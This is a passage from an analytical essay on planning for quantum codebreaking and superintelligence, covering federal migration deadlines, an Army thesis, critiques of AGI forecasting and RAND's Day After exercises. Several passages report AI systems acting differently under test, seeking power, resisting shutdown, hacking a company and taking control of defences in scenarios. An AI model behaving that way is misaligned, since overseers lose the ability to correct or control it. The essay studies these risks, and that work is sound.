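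On 22 June 2026 President Trump brought the main deadlines forward. His order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), requires civilian agencies to switch their most important systems to the new key establishment by the end of 2030 and to the new signatures by the end of 2031. The later date for signatures makes sense, because an adversary can store messages now and decrypt them once it has a quantum computer, but a signature it forges then is useful only if somebody still trusts the old scheme. Two days later the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to submit plans within 120 days and to move their remaining systems by 2035 (MeriTalk, *OMB Issues Marching Orders to Agencies for PQC Migration*). In October NIST published guidance on which systems to move first (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*).

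Military and intelligence systems have a separate timetable. From 1 January 2027, new purchases must support the new algorithms, though *The 2027 Procurement Gate* notes exceptions, including one for some systems that already have official validation. Stern (2026), in slides for the NSA, says that all equipment should be able to use quantum-resistant encryption by 2030 and that every system should be quantum-resistant by 2031.

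Trump's order describes adversaries decrypting American data "once large-scale quantum computers are operational". The "if" of 2022 has become "once", the foreshortening Nordmann complained about. This probably did little harm here, because long-lived secrets are worth protecting even without certainty that such a computer will be built. The change matters more for setting the deadline. Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the Department of Energy, told FedScoop, in *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*, that 2031 was "way too late". But someone who saw a 5% chance of such a computer by 2040 could reasonably prefer the original goal of 2035.

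### The case against hurrying

Peter Gutmann, a computer security researcher at the University of Auckland, thinks the whole effort is a mistake. In *Why Quantum Cryptanalysis is Bollocks*, he compares it to a giant German railway gun of the Second World War, which took thousands of men to operate and fired about 50 shells at Sevastopol, though a few aircraft could have done the same work. He argues that real attackers rarely bother with exotic attacks on encryption because ordinary software flaws are much easier to exploit, and that replacing sound encryption takes engineers away from fixing those flaws.

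He also argues that quantum computers have made almost no progress at factoring. They factored 15 in 2001 and 21 in 2012, using tricks that took advantage of knowing the answer. In *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records*, Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025) matched these records without a quantum computer, using a dog, an abacus and an 8-bit home computer. Schneier (2025), in *Cheating on Quantum Computing Benchmarks*, cites their paper for a higher figure, 35, as the largest number a quantum computer has legitimately factored.

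Gutmann's stronger objection is about wasted effort. Even *Bollocks* (2025), a quantum researcher's reply to him, agrees that companies have more urgent security problems. His argument from the factoring record is weaker. He jokingly draws a line through his two data points and concludes that quantum computers will need about two thousand years to catch up with ordinary ones. Two data points are too few for a forecast, as they were for predicting when brain implants would produce normal speech. Bernstein (2025) adds that the same reasoning would have ruled out landing on the Moon.

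Small demonstrations may be a poor guide to progress, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He wrote that asking when a quantum computer will factor 35 is like asking the Manhattan Project's physicists in 1943 when they would produce a small nuclear explosion. A quantum computer can do very little without error correction, but engineers can scale it up once error correction works well. The physicists did have evidence of progress by 1943, however, because Fermi's reactor in Chicago had sustained a chain reaction in December 1942. Willow's longer-lived logical qubit is a similar kind of evidence. Pappalardo and colleagues propose a further milestone, which is to solve an old 512-bit encryption problem that ordinary computers can already solve. This would require every component of the full attack but only about 6,700 cat qubits, so sceptics could watch for it.

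Valsorda (2026), in *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, answers Gutmann from the defender's side. He admits that he does not follow all the physics, but says the bet is on whether "a CRQC [code-breaking quantum computer] will NOT exist in 2030". He does not see how a non-expert could read what the experts say and put the chance of one existing by then below 1%. That is a good reason to take the threat seriously, but a 1% chance does not justify every precaution, and defenders still have to weigh what each one costs.

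Some doubters accept part of this. Hallam-Baker (2024), in a reply headed *Why Quantum Cryptanalysis is Bollocks*, expects people who bet on quantum computers to lose their money, but allows at least a 1% chance that someone will build one. Farrell (2024), in the same discussion, mostly agrees with Gutmann and considers the threat very unlikely, but thinks the damage it could do makes "hybrid" key exchange worthwhile, which combines an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. Using both methods largely answers another of Gutmann's complaints, that lattice encryption has had little practical use and that nearly half of the candidates submitted to NIST have already been broken.

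Farrell wanted people to relax about signatures. Valsorda had planned to give similar advice, but changed his mind in 2026 after two papers sharply reduced estimates of the resources needed to break elliptic-curve cryptography. So people who disagree widely about how likely such a machine is can still agree to protect stored messages now. Their disagreement mainly affects how quickly they would replace signatures.

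### If the machine never comes

In 2024 the White House estimated that moving the government's priority systems to the new encryption would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, not counting military and intelligence systems. If the switch would prevent $71 billion in losses, the break-even probability is 10%. If nobody ever builds the machine, the government will have wasted much of the money, along with years of work by scarce engineers.

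Some drawbacks would remain after the switch. An ML-DSA signature takes up at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature, and systems would have to handle the extra data indefinitely. New software also brings new bugs. *Has quantum cryptanalysis actually achieved anything?* (Laurie, 2025) quotes a message in which Gutmann wrote that the switch discards decades of accumulated fixes and is "a major net loss for security".

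Agencies would still have an inventory of their encryption, which many now lack, and fewer obsolete systems. They would also find it easier to replace an algorithm if someone broke it with an ordinary computer. The budget office told them to make the change as part of normal hardware replacement and software development, which should reduce the extra cost. Unlike a missile shield, better encryption gives a rival no new reason to strike first or build more weapons.

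### Which of these advantages superintelligence has

The quantum threat is unusually easy to plan for, partly because everyone can agree on what the machine has to do. In the expert survey, the task is to factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in under 24 hours. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) states the attack as a formal theorem, with a required success rate and a list of resources. Anyone can check a claimed success by multiplying the two factors. Superintelligence has no agreed test, so nobody could check Musk's announcement in November 2026 that it had arrived. A military study can avoid this problem by replacing "superintelligence" with a particular ability, such as tracking every submerged submarine in the Atlantic for a month. The study would then have a clear condition to start from, but it would be about submarine detection rather than superintelligence.

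A country can also protect itself against the quantum threat without its enemy's cooperation, by adopting lattice encryption. Superintelligence in general has no such remedy, though some of its supposed consequences have partial ones. For example, a government worried about Mitre's million programmers could start repairing its networks now. Lattice encryption itself is less certain to work against superintelligence, because it is secure only as long as nobody finds a fast way to solve the underlying problems, and a machine far better than people at mathematics might find one.

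Cost is the hardest of the three to carry over. An agency can count the systems that need new encryption and estimate the price of each. An analyst can price a data centre or a programme of network repairs in much the same way. But the cost of a crash programme or a moratorium on superintelligence depends mostly on how China responds, which an analyst can't estimate from an inventory.

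## A US Army thesis on an enemy superintelligence

Anyone who studies how an enemy would use a superintelligence has to imagine its abilities first. In *Singularity Race*, a master's thesis at the US Army Command and General Staff College, Major Kyle Hopkins (2022) tried to do both. He asked how an adversary could use a superintelligence to replace the United States as the dominant world power. He had found a lot of military writing on ordinary AI but little on superintelligence. The thesis includes a notice that its conclusions are his own and do not necessarily represent the views of the college or the government.

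He made four assumptions:

1. AGI arrives by 2035 and advances to superintelligence by 2040.
2. An adversary of the United States develops it first and does not share it or let it spread.
3. The superintelligence is controllable. It has no drives of its own and acts as an extension of its owner's will.
4. The world of 2040 is one of "competitive coexistence", mainly between the United States and China.

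Hopkins wrote that he wanted to find weaknesses, so he chose the assumptions that could create the greatest risk. That is a reasonable way to set up a stress test. Engineers also design bridges for unusually heavy loads without predicting that such a load will ever cross.

### How a story became a risk rating

Hopkins adapted a method that Hannah Kosow and Robert Gaßner described in 2008. Normally, an organisation picks a future it wants, and its staff and outside experts write a story about how to get there. Hopkins instead started from an outcome the United States wants to avoid. He also worked alone, with comments from his thesis committee in place of the usual workshop.

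To work out what the machine could do, he listed what AI could already do, what AGI would require, and the fields an owner would want it to master. He then combined these by what he called "intuitive inference". For example, he inferred from deepfakes and fluent language that the machine could impersonate anyone in a live call. This gave him 13 abilities in three tiers, with the upper tiers depending on the lower ones.

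The tiers are the most useful part of the method, because a defence against a low-tier ability also weakens the abilities above it. They also show how much depends on the single inference that a superintelligence could achieve "network dominance", the power to take over computer networks. By his own account, every ability in his story either requires this power or gains greatly from it. As with Mitre's million programmers, whether the superintelligence could achieve it depends on how well the defenders can repair their networks.

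Hopkins sketched four futures that differed in how hostile the great powers were and how much they cooperated on AGI. But he wrote only one story, "Operation Daedalus", which starts near the middle of his chart of these futures. Its villain is the head of a technology company who owns the first superintelligence. After the great powers exhaust themselves in a war, the superintelligence addresses the United Nations and asks humanity to trust it.

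Officers call this kind of writing "fictional intelligence", meaning fiction about future war that draws on real research. Hopkins credits one early example, Hector Bywater's 1925 book about a Pacific war, with prompting the United States to rewrite its plan for fighting Japan.

In the last step, he picked out three things damaged in the story and rated each one on scales from a military manual on risk.

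| What the story damages | Strategic value | Impact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of the American homeland as a base for operations | Vital | Existential | Extreme |
| Command of forces deployed abroad | Global | Catastrophic | Major |
| Diplomatic and economic interests abroad | Regional | Catastrophic | Major |

The table has no column for probability. Both charts that Hopkins reproduces from the manual have "consequence" in their titles, and he took the consequences from a story he had written to be catastrophic. The same method would rate an asteroid strike on Washington as an extreme risk, however unlikely it was. The ratings measure how bad the story would be if it came true, but Hopkins leaves out that condition in the abstract, where he writes that superintelligence "poses an extreme risk to future operations".

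### Testing the assumptions

Hopkins deliberately took his dates from the early end of the estimates available in 2022. They look less bold now, since many experts expect AGI within a decade. His five-year step from AGI to superintelligence has weaker support. He argued that any AGI could get there just by improving the knowledge and abilities it already had, but he acknowledged that it would have to test its ideas in the physical world, which takes time and resources. He also wrote that the question of superintelligence is "not if but when", which treats a supposition as fact, a move Nordmann criticised. The thesis did not need this claim, because a stress test is just as useful when the threat is uncertain.

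The second assumption went against his own evidence. In his review of the field, he gave the United States and its allies a slight edge over China, and American companies had 95.6% of the market for AI chips. Rendall and colleagues, writing four years later, doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They add that the US government does not consistently act as if it were in a race either, since it has let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

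The adversary in the story is not China. Hopkins argued that a private owner might well be the first to have a superintelligence, and compared Elon Musk's $44 billion offer for Twitter with the annual output of whole countries. The warning that the adversary may be a company, even an American one, is fair. But unlike a state, a company has to hide its machine from its own government.

The story depends even more on nobody else having a superintelligence. Hopkins wrote that an opposing one would be the best countermeasure to network dominance. If a rival reached the same level within a few months, most of the story might fail at its first step.

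The fourth assumption comes from *Global Trends 2040*, a 2021 report by the US National Intelligence Council. Of its five futures, Hopkins chose the middle one of the three closest to current trends, so here he broke his own rule of assuming the greatest risk. If AGI arrives in 2035 and is as transformative as he expects, the world should look very different by 2040. Yet he keeps the setting of a report whose five main trends, as he lists them, do not include a transformation by AI. He could partly avoid this inconsistency by supposing that the owner keeps the machine secret.

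A planner who wanted to add the missing column would have to multiply the probabilities of the four assumptions. If, for illustration, each assumption has a 50% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the probability that all four hold is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The probability that the adversary's plan succeeds would be lower still, because it could fail even if all four assumptions hold.

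### The danger that the third assumption removes

Hopkins knew that control was doubtful. He thought a machine without drives of its own was feasible, but wrote that "the opposite must be planned for". He reviewed ways for an owner to limit what the machine can do, such as sealing it off from the outside world, and ways to shape what it wants, such as training it in human ethics first. He saw that limiting the machine is partly self-defeating, because a sealed or stunted machine is of little use to its owner. Since nobody knew which method would work, he assumed that one would and did not plan for the case where none did.

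Rendall and colleagues call any analysis that ignores loss of control "drastically incomplete". They point out that trainers can reward a system for what it does without knowing why it does it, so a system that behaves well in training may behave very differently in use. The most advanced systems can often recognise a test and sometimes adapt to it. Gaining power and resources and preventing anyone from switching it off would also help a machine achieve almost any goal.

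Rendall and colleagues cite several reports as evidence that AI systems already break rules knowingly. One is an August 2026 investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, into how OpenAI's agents came to hack the AI company Hugging Face. Rendall and colleagues do not claim that disaster is certain. They report that 40% of the researchers in the 2023 survey saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043.

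In the thesis, the machine can manipulate officials, soldiers and whole populations, but not its owner. This is consistent with the assumption that the machine wants nothing, since it then has no reason to deceive anyone for its own ends. But the owner's safety depends entirely on that assumption, because the owner has no better defence against the machine than its victims have.

The assumption also affects which advice looks sensible. Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose an American crash programme would cut the chance that an adversary gets a superintelligence first from 40% to 20%, but haste would raise the chance that the first machine escapes control from 5% to 30%. Someone who assumes control sees the danger halved. Someone who counts both dangers gets

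without the programme: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 43%

with the programme: 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 44%

The total barely changes, but with the programme most of it is the chance that nobody controls the machine, which could mean human extinction.

Hopkins called for research into international cooperation and for regulation before anyone builds AGI, rather than a crash programme. He also asked how a company would verify that it could control an AGI. This advice is better than his assumption. A study may hold one factor fixed to examine the others, and the phrase "any analysis" is too sweeping if it is meant to exclude that. But this assumption is the safer of the two, although Hopkins said he chose his assumptions for the greatest risk.

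### A warning that nobody can verify

Hopkins borrowed an example from Nassim Taleb's *The Black Swan*. If someone had required locks on cockpit doors before 11 September 2001, the hijackers could not have turned airliners into weapons, and nobody would have known what the locks had prevented. Hopkins concluded that correct predictions are "generally impossible to verify when they are taken seriously". He added that the true significance of his study would be realised only if its predictions did not come true.

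He is right that a successful precaution can look like a waste. The trouble is that a needless precaution looks exactly the same. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a danger is real, and that precautions would stop it 95% of the time. If the government takes them and nothing happens, the probability that the danger was real becomes

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5) ≈ 49%

The government has learned almost nothing from the quiet years, so neither the person who gave the warning nor the critics can claim them as proof. Suppose instead that the government ignores the warning, and that a real danger would have struck 80% of the time. If nothing happens, the probability that the danger was real falls to 0.1 / 0.6, or about 17%, so a warning is much easier to test when the government ignores it.

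Even if the Pentagon heeded Hopkins, parts of his argument could still turn out to be wrong. Most of the precautions he discusses would limit what a superintelligence could do to the armed forces but would not stop anyone from building one. If 2040 passes without a superintelligence, his first assumption will have been wrong whether or not the Army changed how it sends orders.

The Army can also test some of the weaknesses now. His bibliography includes a 2019 news report about criminals who used a faked voice to take $243,000 from a company. An exercise could send faked orders to a headquarters and count how many the staff obey. If the staff caught even the best fakes, the second rating in his table would lose some support, though a superintelligence might make better fakes. Adopting a precaution in only some places can also provide evidence. If only some airlines had locked their cockpits,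 investigators could have compared them with the rest, and a failed attempt to force a locked door would have been evidence that the threat was real.

Hopkins praises *The Battle of Dorking*, an 1871 story by George Chesney in which Germany invades Britain with new weapons. Chesney believed that England was doomed if it did not reform its army and the Germans ever crossed the Channel. The story became so popular that the prime minister mentioned it when explaining why he opposed more defence spending. Germany never invaded England, which is evidence against forecasts of an invasion. But Chesney's claim was conditional, and it was never tested because the Germans never crossed. If nobody builds a superintelligence, most of Hopkins's thesis will go untested for the same reason.

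### The case for the fantastic

Some military writers want much more speculation. In *The Singleton Paradox*, published in a Marine Corps University journal, Zweibelson (2023) took up Nick Bostrom's idea of a singleton, a single authority that makes the highest-level decisions for all of civilisation. A superintelligence might become one. Zweibelson complained that officers mostly discuss how AI will change tactics and how to keep humans "in the loop". Every theory of war so far has come from human minds. If a machine developed a better theory that no human could follow, the humans in the loop would have nothing useful to contribute.

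Zweibelson argued that large organisations see the world in categories they formed in the past, so incremental thinking will miss a change of this kind. He concluded that militaries have to turn from the practical to "the fantastic". For readers who found this absurd, he cited a *New York Times* article from 1903, published a few weeks before the Wright brothers flew. The article, which he called informed and rational, said that aeroplanes were 10 million years away.

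Zweibelson's example shows that confident, well-informed people can be badly wrong about a technology, but not how often they are, because he chose it knowing what happened next. People remember the sceptics who were wrong about flight more readily than those who were right about machines that never worked. The earlier cases in this field are mixed. Anyone who gave up on the hydrogen bomb late in 1950 was soon wrong, but people who doubted Reagan's shield have been right for more than four decades, and nobody has built Drexler's assemblers. To use the 1903 article as evidence about superintelligence, Zweibelson would need to list technologies that experts had dismissed, chosen without regard to whether they were later built, and count how many were.

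The Wrights had already flown gliders, so a sceptic could have learned more from watching them at work than from imagining a world full of aircraft. Zweibelson's example is therefore a better argument for checking the premise than for moving to the fantastic.

The political scientist James Fearon instead questions how anyone can define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. This answers people who dismiss the threat, but it does not help a planner decide what to do about it. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. If so, Hopkins's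 13 abilities are probably too close to what humans can already do, and an officer who took the singleton seriously would have even less to work with.

In 2023 Zweibelson thought that superintelligent singletons were "decades if not centuries away", so he was mostly asking readers to imagine them. But in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, Zweibelson (2026) predicts AI that exceeds human cognitive ability within "the next decade or less". He treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, which makes superintelligence seem as close as AGI. The article opens with a scenario in which OpenAI announces AGI in late 2026 with clear scientific evidence. In this scenario, the American system takes control of the country's defences in May 2030, the Chinese system responds within 12 hours, and the two destroy each other along with almost all advanced technology.

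OpenAI's president said in September 2026 that he thought AGI was here, but he offered no test. Zweibelson's scenario includes the danger that Hopkins excluded by assumption, since the American machine asks for control and gets it. But a forecast, unlike a supposition, needs evidence, and a wrong newspaper article from 1903 doesn't provide it.

### Do the stories contradict themselves?

Jon Lindsay, who teaches cybersecurity and international affairs at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks much of this writing is worse than speculative. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), he compares it to religious prophecy about the end of the world. He argues that stories about AGI rest on contradictions, so any conclusion follows from them. His main example is *Genesis*, the last book by former Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, written with the technology executives Eric Schmidt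 and Craig Mundie.

The rule he has in mind is the principle of explosion. Suppose an author asserts both that AI will make deterrence stable and that it will not. Then anyone can prove that the Moon is made of cheese:

1. AI will make deterrence stable. (The author's first claim.)
2. So either AI will make deterrence stable or the Moon is made of cheese. (An "or" statement is true if either part is.)
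3. AI will not make deterrence stable. (The author's second claim.)
4. So the Moon is made of cheese. (Step 3 rules out the other option in step 2.)

Lindsay gives essentially this derivation but calls it a fallacy. In classical logic every step is valid. The fault is in the premises, which cannot both be true, and the cure is to give one of them up. (Some logicians reject the rule and use "paraconsistent" systems, in which a contradiction does not imply everything.)

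He also translates the rule's Latin name as "from falsehood follows anything", which can mislead, because the proof needs a contradiction, not just a false statement. Germany had no atomic bomb in 1944, but a historian who supposes that it did cannot prove whatever they like about the war. A what-if study with a false premise can still be reasoned well or badly.

Lindsay contrasts two claims in *Genesis*, that AI will become "a key determinant of order in the world" and that it is "an unselectively destabilizing force". These claims don't have to contradict each other. The sentence containing the second claim goes on to say what happens if the emergence of AI is "unmanaged", so at least part of it is conditional. Even without that condition, one technology can both shape order and threaten to end it, as nuclear weapons did during the Cold War.

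In Lindsay's second pair, leaders cannot trust "their most solid intelligence", yet machines can kill people with "little degree of uncertainty". These claims are about different things, since a missile can hit within a metre of its target while the government that fired it is completely wrong about what the enemy intends. In a third passage, the authors expect that if the future is a competition for a single dominant intelligence, humanity will either lose control of a race among many actors or suffer the supremacy of one winner. They present these outcomes as alternatives. None of the three is a contradiction in the wording that Lindsay quotes.

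His complaint that "anything could happen" describes a fault other than contradiction. A contradiction implies every claim, but a statement such as "there will be order or there will not" implies almost nothing, because it is true whatever happens. The passage about a race or a supreme winner is closer to the second kind. It excludes some futures, such as a stable balance between several powers, but gives a defence ministry little idea which of the two bad outcomes to prepare for. *Genesis* can fairly be expected to state the conditions under which each would occur. The charge of contradiction does not apply to Hopkins either, since his four assumptions could all be true together, even if the dates fit awkwardly.

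### Who gains from the threat

Lindsay is more persuasive about motives. He argues that any discussion of AGI has to begin with the strong incentives to exaggerate both its benefits and its dangers. He cites forecasts of $3 trillion of investment in American data centres by 2029, money that investors will supply only if they expect extraordinary returns. The AI companies that stand to gain from AGI also call for safety rules, which would make it harder for smaller rivals to compete. Defence contractors and the offices that buy weapons can use the prospect of a Chinese or Russian victory to sell their own projects.

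Incentives also influence which dangers people study. Lindsay compares this with cybersecurity, where writers have dwelt on catastrophic attacks more than on espionage, which is far more common. Even if each study of a catastrophic attack is sound, a minister who reads only those will have a distorted picture. Rendall and colleagues report a similar finding by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people and organisations associated with the United States have built and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Some of these people probably believe it. Rendall and colleagues also note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry.

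If a company would warn of a Chinese superintelligence whether or not one was likely, officials learn nothing from its warning. They learn more from people with less to gain, and Rendall and colleagues point out that many of the experts who have signed a public statement about extinction from AI are independent of the industry. Hopkins had no product to sell, but he wrote that his story was meant to create "buy in" for reducing the risks, which gave him a reason to choose the most alarming version.

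Lindsay himself puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero". By AGI he means a single system that exceeds human abilities in all areas, which is closer to superintelligence. His main reason is that AI can observe, predict and act, but cannot supply the goals and values that guide a military decision, because it does not care about anything. He admits that a short article cannot cover the question adequately. He also distrusts forecasts that look precise.

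The argument has some force against stories in which a machine decides to take over, but it is much weaker against Hopkins's thesis. There, the owner supplies the goals and the machine only has to pursue them, which it can do without caring about anything, just as a missile can.

Lindsay would rather study the trouble that AI could cause without any superintelligence. He asks what would happen if the investment boom collapsed, or if leaders started a war expecting their AI to win it and then found that it could not. These are also what-if questions, but the events they describe resemble things that have happened before.

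### Takahashi's branch points

An author can avoid both contradiction and emptiness by saying which conditions lead to which future. Koichi Takahashi of the Japanese research institute RIKEN does this for four futures in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023), first published in Japanese in 2018. In the singleton scenario, one superintelligence gains a decisive advantage, which he defines as having an effective answer to every possible move by its opponents. In the multipolar scenario, such an advantage is technically possible, but treaties or other outside factors prevent it. In the ecosystem scenario, machines stop improving before any of them can gain such an advantage, and many run side by side, so entangled with human life that nobody can switch them off. In the upper-bound scenario, machines never learn to operate without human instructions.

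Six constraints determine which of these happens.

| Constraint | The question it raises |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Can a machine cope with varied tasks without instructions, at a realistic cost? |
| Self-improvement | Can it design a better version of itself without more computing power? |
| Energy | How much energy does it take to compute far beyond the human level? |
| Physical infrastructure | How quickly can it invent and test new hardware? |
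| Relative advantage | How far ahead must it be to outguess its rivals? |
| Locality | How widely can it spread before signals between its parts take too long? |

If machines never achieve autonomy, the result is the upper-bound scenario. A singleton has to overcome or avoid all six constraints, some of which can be roughly calculated. Takahashi estimates that a conventional computer must use at least about 10⁻¹⁸ joules for each arithmetic operation. By his figures, the brain does 10¹⁶ calculations a second on 10 watts, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules per calculation. If the two kinds of operation are comparable, a conventional computer could be at most about 1,000 times as efficient as a brain, but going far beyond human performance would still take a great deal of energy.

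The fifth constraint bears most directly on Hopkins's expectation that the first superintelligence would keep pulling further ahead of any later one. Takahashi points out that many problems grow much faster than the computing power available to solve them. Suppose each side in a crisis has ten options at every step. Looking one step further ahead takes ten times as much computing, so a machine with 1,000 times its rival's power can look only three steps further. A small lead would therefore not be decisive. But he allows that a lucky, temporary lead could become permanent if its owner used it before the others caught up.

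Takahashi also states his assumptions. He assumes that inventions spread to everyone after a certain time, whereas Hopkins assumes that superintelligence never does. He also assumes that people will build anything the laws of physics allow if they invest enough in it, which Nordmann would dispute. His scenarios overlap a little, since a multipolar world could still turn into a singleton. He gives no probabilities, and his stated purpose was to find the branch points rather than to predict the future.

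Hopkins's recommendations can be sorted by branch. He wanted research on how commanders should confirm orders when an enemy can alter anything on a network and imitate any general. This research is worth doing in all four branches, including the one in which machines never work without instructions, because criminals can already fake a voice. He also wanted research on shutting down the internet nationwide. An actual shutdown would do enormous damage, so it makes sense only against something close to a singleton. His hardest question was whether the Army should rely less on digital and automated systems. He saw that doing so would protect the Army from a superintelligence but could leave it weaker, in the meantime, than rivals who kept automating. The right answer depends on which branch the world is on, so he could not choose one from a single story.

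## RAND's exercises on the day after artificial general intelligence

Hopkins wrote one story about an enemy superintelligence and worked out its consequences alone. RAND researchers also write stories, but they give them to groups of officials and analysts, who have two hours to decide what to tell the president. Several of the dangers in these stories come from a list that Jim Mitre and Joel Predd published in February 2025. Mitre presented the list to the Senate the following month.

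### The five problems

| Problem | What AGI might do |
|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | Give the first country to have it a sudden, decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to reply in kind |
| Systemic shifts | Change the balance of power as armed forces adopt it, for example by helping those that hide or those that search |
| Empowered nonexperts | Coach amateurs through the steps of making dangerous weapons, such as malware |
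| Artificial entities | Act on its own in ways its makers did not intend, and resist attempts to switch it off |
| Instability | Frighten rivals into an arms race or a pre-emptive attack while they are still trying to build it |

Mitre told the senators that the five problems could serve as a rubric for judging how the next National Defense Strategy dealt with AGI. The list is useful because, in Mitre's view, progress on one problem can make another worse. The crash programme and the moratorium he described both carry this risk, as do less drastic measures. For example, restricting the best models to a few vetted users would keep them away from amateurs but could also slow their adoption by the armed forces.

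Two of the problems lead to conflicting predictions. A wonder weapon would give the advantage to whoever gets AGI first. But Mitre also cited the political scientist Michael Horowitz for the view that adopting a technology well has usually mattered more than inventing it. If that is true of AGI, a country that gets it six months late and reorganises its forces around it could overtake the inventor, and a crash programme would be worth much less.

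RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025) says the five problems will become real "the moment" an AGI comes online. Some would probably start earlier. A model could teach amateurs dangerous skills while still being poor at most other work, and instability requires only that governments believe a rival is close to AGI. Mitre himself said that perceptions of AGI could matter as much as the technology.

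The rubric does not weight the problems, so two strategists could apply it honestly and reach opposite conclusions. It also leaves out what a strategy would be worth if AGI did not arrive, so a plan could address all five problems and still waste most of its budget.

### A million programmers instead of "AGI"

In the question about a million top programmers, Mitre asked the senators about a particular ability instead of AGI, which people define in different ways. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found in *Infinite Potential* that players' advice in Two Moonshots, one of RAND's exercises, depended on how each player defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Players could therefore disagree about what to do because they had different machines in mind.

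Programming ability is also easier to check. Testers could give the model old software with known flaws and compare its results with those of expert programmers. A machine that wrote superb software but could not run a supply depot could meet the condition without being AGI.

The number of copies is hard to interpret because copies of one model may share the same blind spots. Suppose each programmer has a 10% chance of finding a certain flaw. If 50 programmers search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. If 50 copies share the same blind spots, adding copies helps much less. A million copies could quickly do a million separate jobs and still miss a flaw that a small, varied team would find.

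Mitre's question also covers only some of the problems on his list. To treat the others the same way, an analyst would have to name an ability for each. For artificial entities, it might be a system's ability to copy itself to outside computers and keep running for a month after its owner tried to shut it down.

### Two hours as the president's advisers

RAND used the Day After method long before it turned to AGI. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, earlier exercises covered the spread of nuclear weapons, and between January and June 1995 researchers ran one on information warfare six times. In its scenario, set around 2000, the United States and its allies fought a war with Iran over a threat to Saudi Arabia. The exercise was meant to refine ideas about information warfare, so it could succeed even though no such war took place.

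*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AGI version works. The organisers invite 10 to 16 people, chosen for their careers and knowledge, who do not have to prepare. In the usual format, they play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Someone playing the Treasury Secretary, for example, should speak for the Treasury's interests but need not imitate any real secretary.

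The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a crisis, using intelligence reports and public information, and they can ask questions. They then discuss their aims and the options their fictional staffs have prepared, and recommend a course of action to the president. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they do the same. At the end, they look back at their first decisions. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done beforehand.

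A notetaker records the issues that decisions depended on, the capabilities the players wanted, and the plans, or "playbooks", they wished someone had written. The notes also include needs that players implied but didn't state, which leaves some room for interpretation. RAND analysts then compare the notes from different runs.

In the runs that Smith and colleagues describe, all the players were on the American side and the designers had written the second turn in advance, so a group that recommended moving forces towards Taiwan in the first turn would not have to deal with a Chinese response in the second. This design keeps the exercise short and makes different runs easier to compare, but it also makes it easier to recommend bold action.

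### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran this exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. It begins after a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents, programs that can act by themselves, carried out the attack without anyone controlling them. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and are taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

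The players' advice depended heavily on who they thought was responsible for the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed Beijing's help immediately to lock down networks. They did not think the United States could mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time, so they wanted a faster way to work out who had carried out an attack, and a back channel to Beijing set up before any crisis.

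They also looked for "no-regret" options, which would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. The players had not shown that all of these options fit the name. Stronger defences at a power station would be useful even if nobody ever built AGI, but cutting off a data centre makes sense only when there is reason to suspect an attack.

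In every run, players wanted to shut down the machines at risk but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. Many of the machines would belong to private companies, and some would come from foreign manufacturers. In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the rogue agents. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics, but they were unsure what would work.

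Two groups also discussed what to tell the public. Some players thought civilians might have to help destroy dangerous machines, while others feared this would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. They agreed only that the government would need a clear message.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior officials ("principals") | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
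| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Analysts made up 33 of the 50 players, and 11 of the 17 current or former officials took part in the same run. Because the groups were so different, agreement across all four runs is more informative than one would expect from the numbers alone. But anything that came up in only one or two runs may have reflected who was playing.

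### Cyber Surprise

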